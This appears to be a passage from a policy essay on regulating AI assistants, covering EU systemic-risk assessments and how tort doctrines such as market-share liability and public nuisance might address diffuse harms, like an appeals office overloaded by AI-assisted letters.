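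The law may be more useful for information pollution and concentrated demand. It lists media pluralism as an interest to protect, so Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI's assessment to cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers. Approved researchers will also be able to request internal data to study systemic risks and check whether OpenAI's countermeasures work. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could also use it to study how often ChatGPT sends people to the same few sellers.

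### Liability for harm that no single act caused

Someone who lost a home while waiting for an appeal might want to sue. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and a harm with many contributors can fail this test. Suppose the appeals office can handle 1,100 letters a week. It would receive 1,000 in any case, and three providers' assistants each add 100, so it falls behind by 200 a week. If one provider's assistant had added none, the office would still have received 1,200, so each provider can argue that the office would have been overloaded anyway.

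Removing any one of the three providers would slow the growth of the backlog by 100 letters a week. Those effects add up to 300, but the backlog grows by only 200 because the office could have handled the first 100 extra letters. Measuring each provider's effect separately therefore overcounts the harm, and a court would need a rule for dividing it.

Courts have sometimes held companies liable even when no one could trace a particular injury to a particular company. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy could not tell which company had made it. California's supreme court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed a similar approach for toxic exposure, when statistics show that a chemical caused, say, a fifth of a town's cancers but not which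 ones. The company would pay for a fifth of the total harm, and every patient would receive a share. American courts have mostly been reluctant to adopt his approach.

The larger obstacle is that those cases began with a wrong, such as selling a dangerous drug. Helping someone write a truthful appeal is not a wrong, and courts seldom compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, also require a defect. They compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a slow reply. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

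Suing as a group does not automatically help either, because a class action normally combines claims that each member could have brought alone. It is poorly suited to cases where nobody has a valid individual claim. Copyright disputes over AI training raise the same difficulty with contributions rather than harms. Removing one obscure author's book from the training data might leave a model just as good, while removing all such books could ruin it, so their combined contribution may be large even though no single book's contribution is measurable.

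Public nuisance law, which protects rights that everyone shares, is a closer match because it starts from harm to the public. But it still requires unreasonable conduct, and courts have disagreed about whether it applies to companies that sell lawful products, as the litigation against opioid distributors showed. Legislators could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring providers to notify a recipient when the number of requests aimed at it passes a stated level. A regulator would then have to prove only that the provider had the count and didn't notify the recipient, without having to identify which request caused the harm.
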